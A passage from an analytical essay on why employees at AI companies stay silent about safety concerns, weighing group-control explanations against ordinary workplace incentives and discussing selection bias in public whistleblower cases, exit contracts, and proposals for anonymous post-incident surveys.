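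Hostility to people who leave is a poor way to distinguish group control from ordinary workplace silence, because ordinary companies show it too. An accountant told Milliken and colleagues that his employer "treated those who left as traitors", and a chemist at a biotechnology firm said that her managers valued loyalty above everything else. Transformer reports that when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, published a critical book, Facebook staff denounced it on social media and the company used a clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. The AI developers have mostly been more polite. Amodei said he largely agreed with Coxon, and a research leader at OpenAI praised the work of three people the company had just dismissed.

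The 2003 interviews suggest that a better test is whether doubters know about each other. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues knew of the same problem and were also reluctant to raise it. One consultant said, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up." Former members of Enroth's groups, by contrast, asked him whether they were the only ones. Worried staff at AI companies are much more like the consultant. Nearly 400 people at OpenAI signed the same petition, and the employees who spoke to Mills said many colleagues shared their fears. The evidence from Enron is mixed, because some people avoided a subject they all knew about and others believed the accounts were sound.

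Silence caused by control should also last after people's money and jobs are safe, as a former church member may still fear hell, whereas silence caused by ordinary incentives should end when the incentives do. The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 comes close to an experiment, because OpenAI had released most former employees from their promises less than two weeks earlier. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. The numbers are tiny, and people who sign open letters are bolder than average, but the pattern is what we would expect from ordinary incentives. Dyck and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers are often legally entitled to a share of the money recovered, and 14 per cent elsewhere.

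Among former employees with no shares, no legal restrictions and a good new job, this test still can't distinguish those who remain too intimidated to speak from those who have nothing to complain about. An anonymous survey of people who left several years ago might distinguish them.

So far, ordinary workplace silence explains most of what happened at Google and OpenAI. It is a weaker explanation for questions about an employee's loyalty, if OpenAI asked them. The threat to vested equity was extreme, but it was financial pressure, which can be explained without a theory of cults. However, the group-control model drew attention to the exit contracts. Research on organisational silence is mostly about why employees don't talk to their bosses, so someone who relied on it alone might have overlooked those contracts.

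### Who gets into the record

Suppressed dissent that worked leaves no record, so every comparison of public cases starts from a distorted sample.

Suppose 200 employees of one company each have a serious concern. Managers deal with 120 of these concerns so well that nobody outside the company hears of them. Another 70 employees drop the subject after a hint that they should. Ten go public, and the company dismisses eight of them. Someone relying on news reports would conclude that the company dismisses 80 per cent of its critics, although it dismissed only 4 per cent of the employees with concerns. They would also miss the 70 who gave up. Public cases can therefore lead readers to overestimate how often a company retaliates and underestimate how often its staff stay silent.

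The collections of cases probably overrepresent whistleblowers who achieved something. All six named whistleblowers in AIWI's published studies had some effect on the company concerned, and people who achieved nothing are probably harder to find. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random, but from published lists of notable whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that all of those people eventually succeeded. The figures on retaliation may therefore be too high, because a dismissal makes a case more famous, or too low, because severe retaliation may have kept other cases from becoming known.

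Public cases also over-represent people who could risk losing their jobs. The whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were 45 years old on average, at least half had a postgraduate degree, and about four in five of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Most of the best-known critics of AI companies were likewise established researchers with other job offers. A junior contractor on a visa may have seen as much as Korbak did but never spoken about it publicly.

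Companies also differ in how many of their internal records have become public. Congress obtained Enron's internal documents after the bankruptcy, and OpenAI's executives testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. No comparable proceeding has released records of safety disputes at Google or Anthropic, which is partly why OpenAI's column in the table looks worse than theirs. Anthropic's "absent" entries are least reliable for the years before mid-2024, when at least one of its agreements barred a former employee from mentioning the agreement's existence.

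AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* asks developers to publish how many internal reports they receive, what came of them, and how many people complained of retaliation. In 2025 five of the six companies it examined had not even published their whistleblowing policies. Such figures would show the concerns that were handled well, but they would leave out everyone who never reported anything.

After an accident, it is possible to count the people who had noticed the danger but kept quiet. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI could have let an outsider anonymously survey everyone who had worked on the test, asking whether they had noticed the weakness beforehand and whom they had told. If thirty people had noticed it and three had reported it, nine-tenths of those who knew had kept quiet, regardless of how many ever spoke to a journalist. Asking staff at a hospital or an airline the same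 questions after an accident would show whether staff at AI developers are any more likely to keep quiet than those at other employers.
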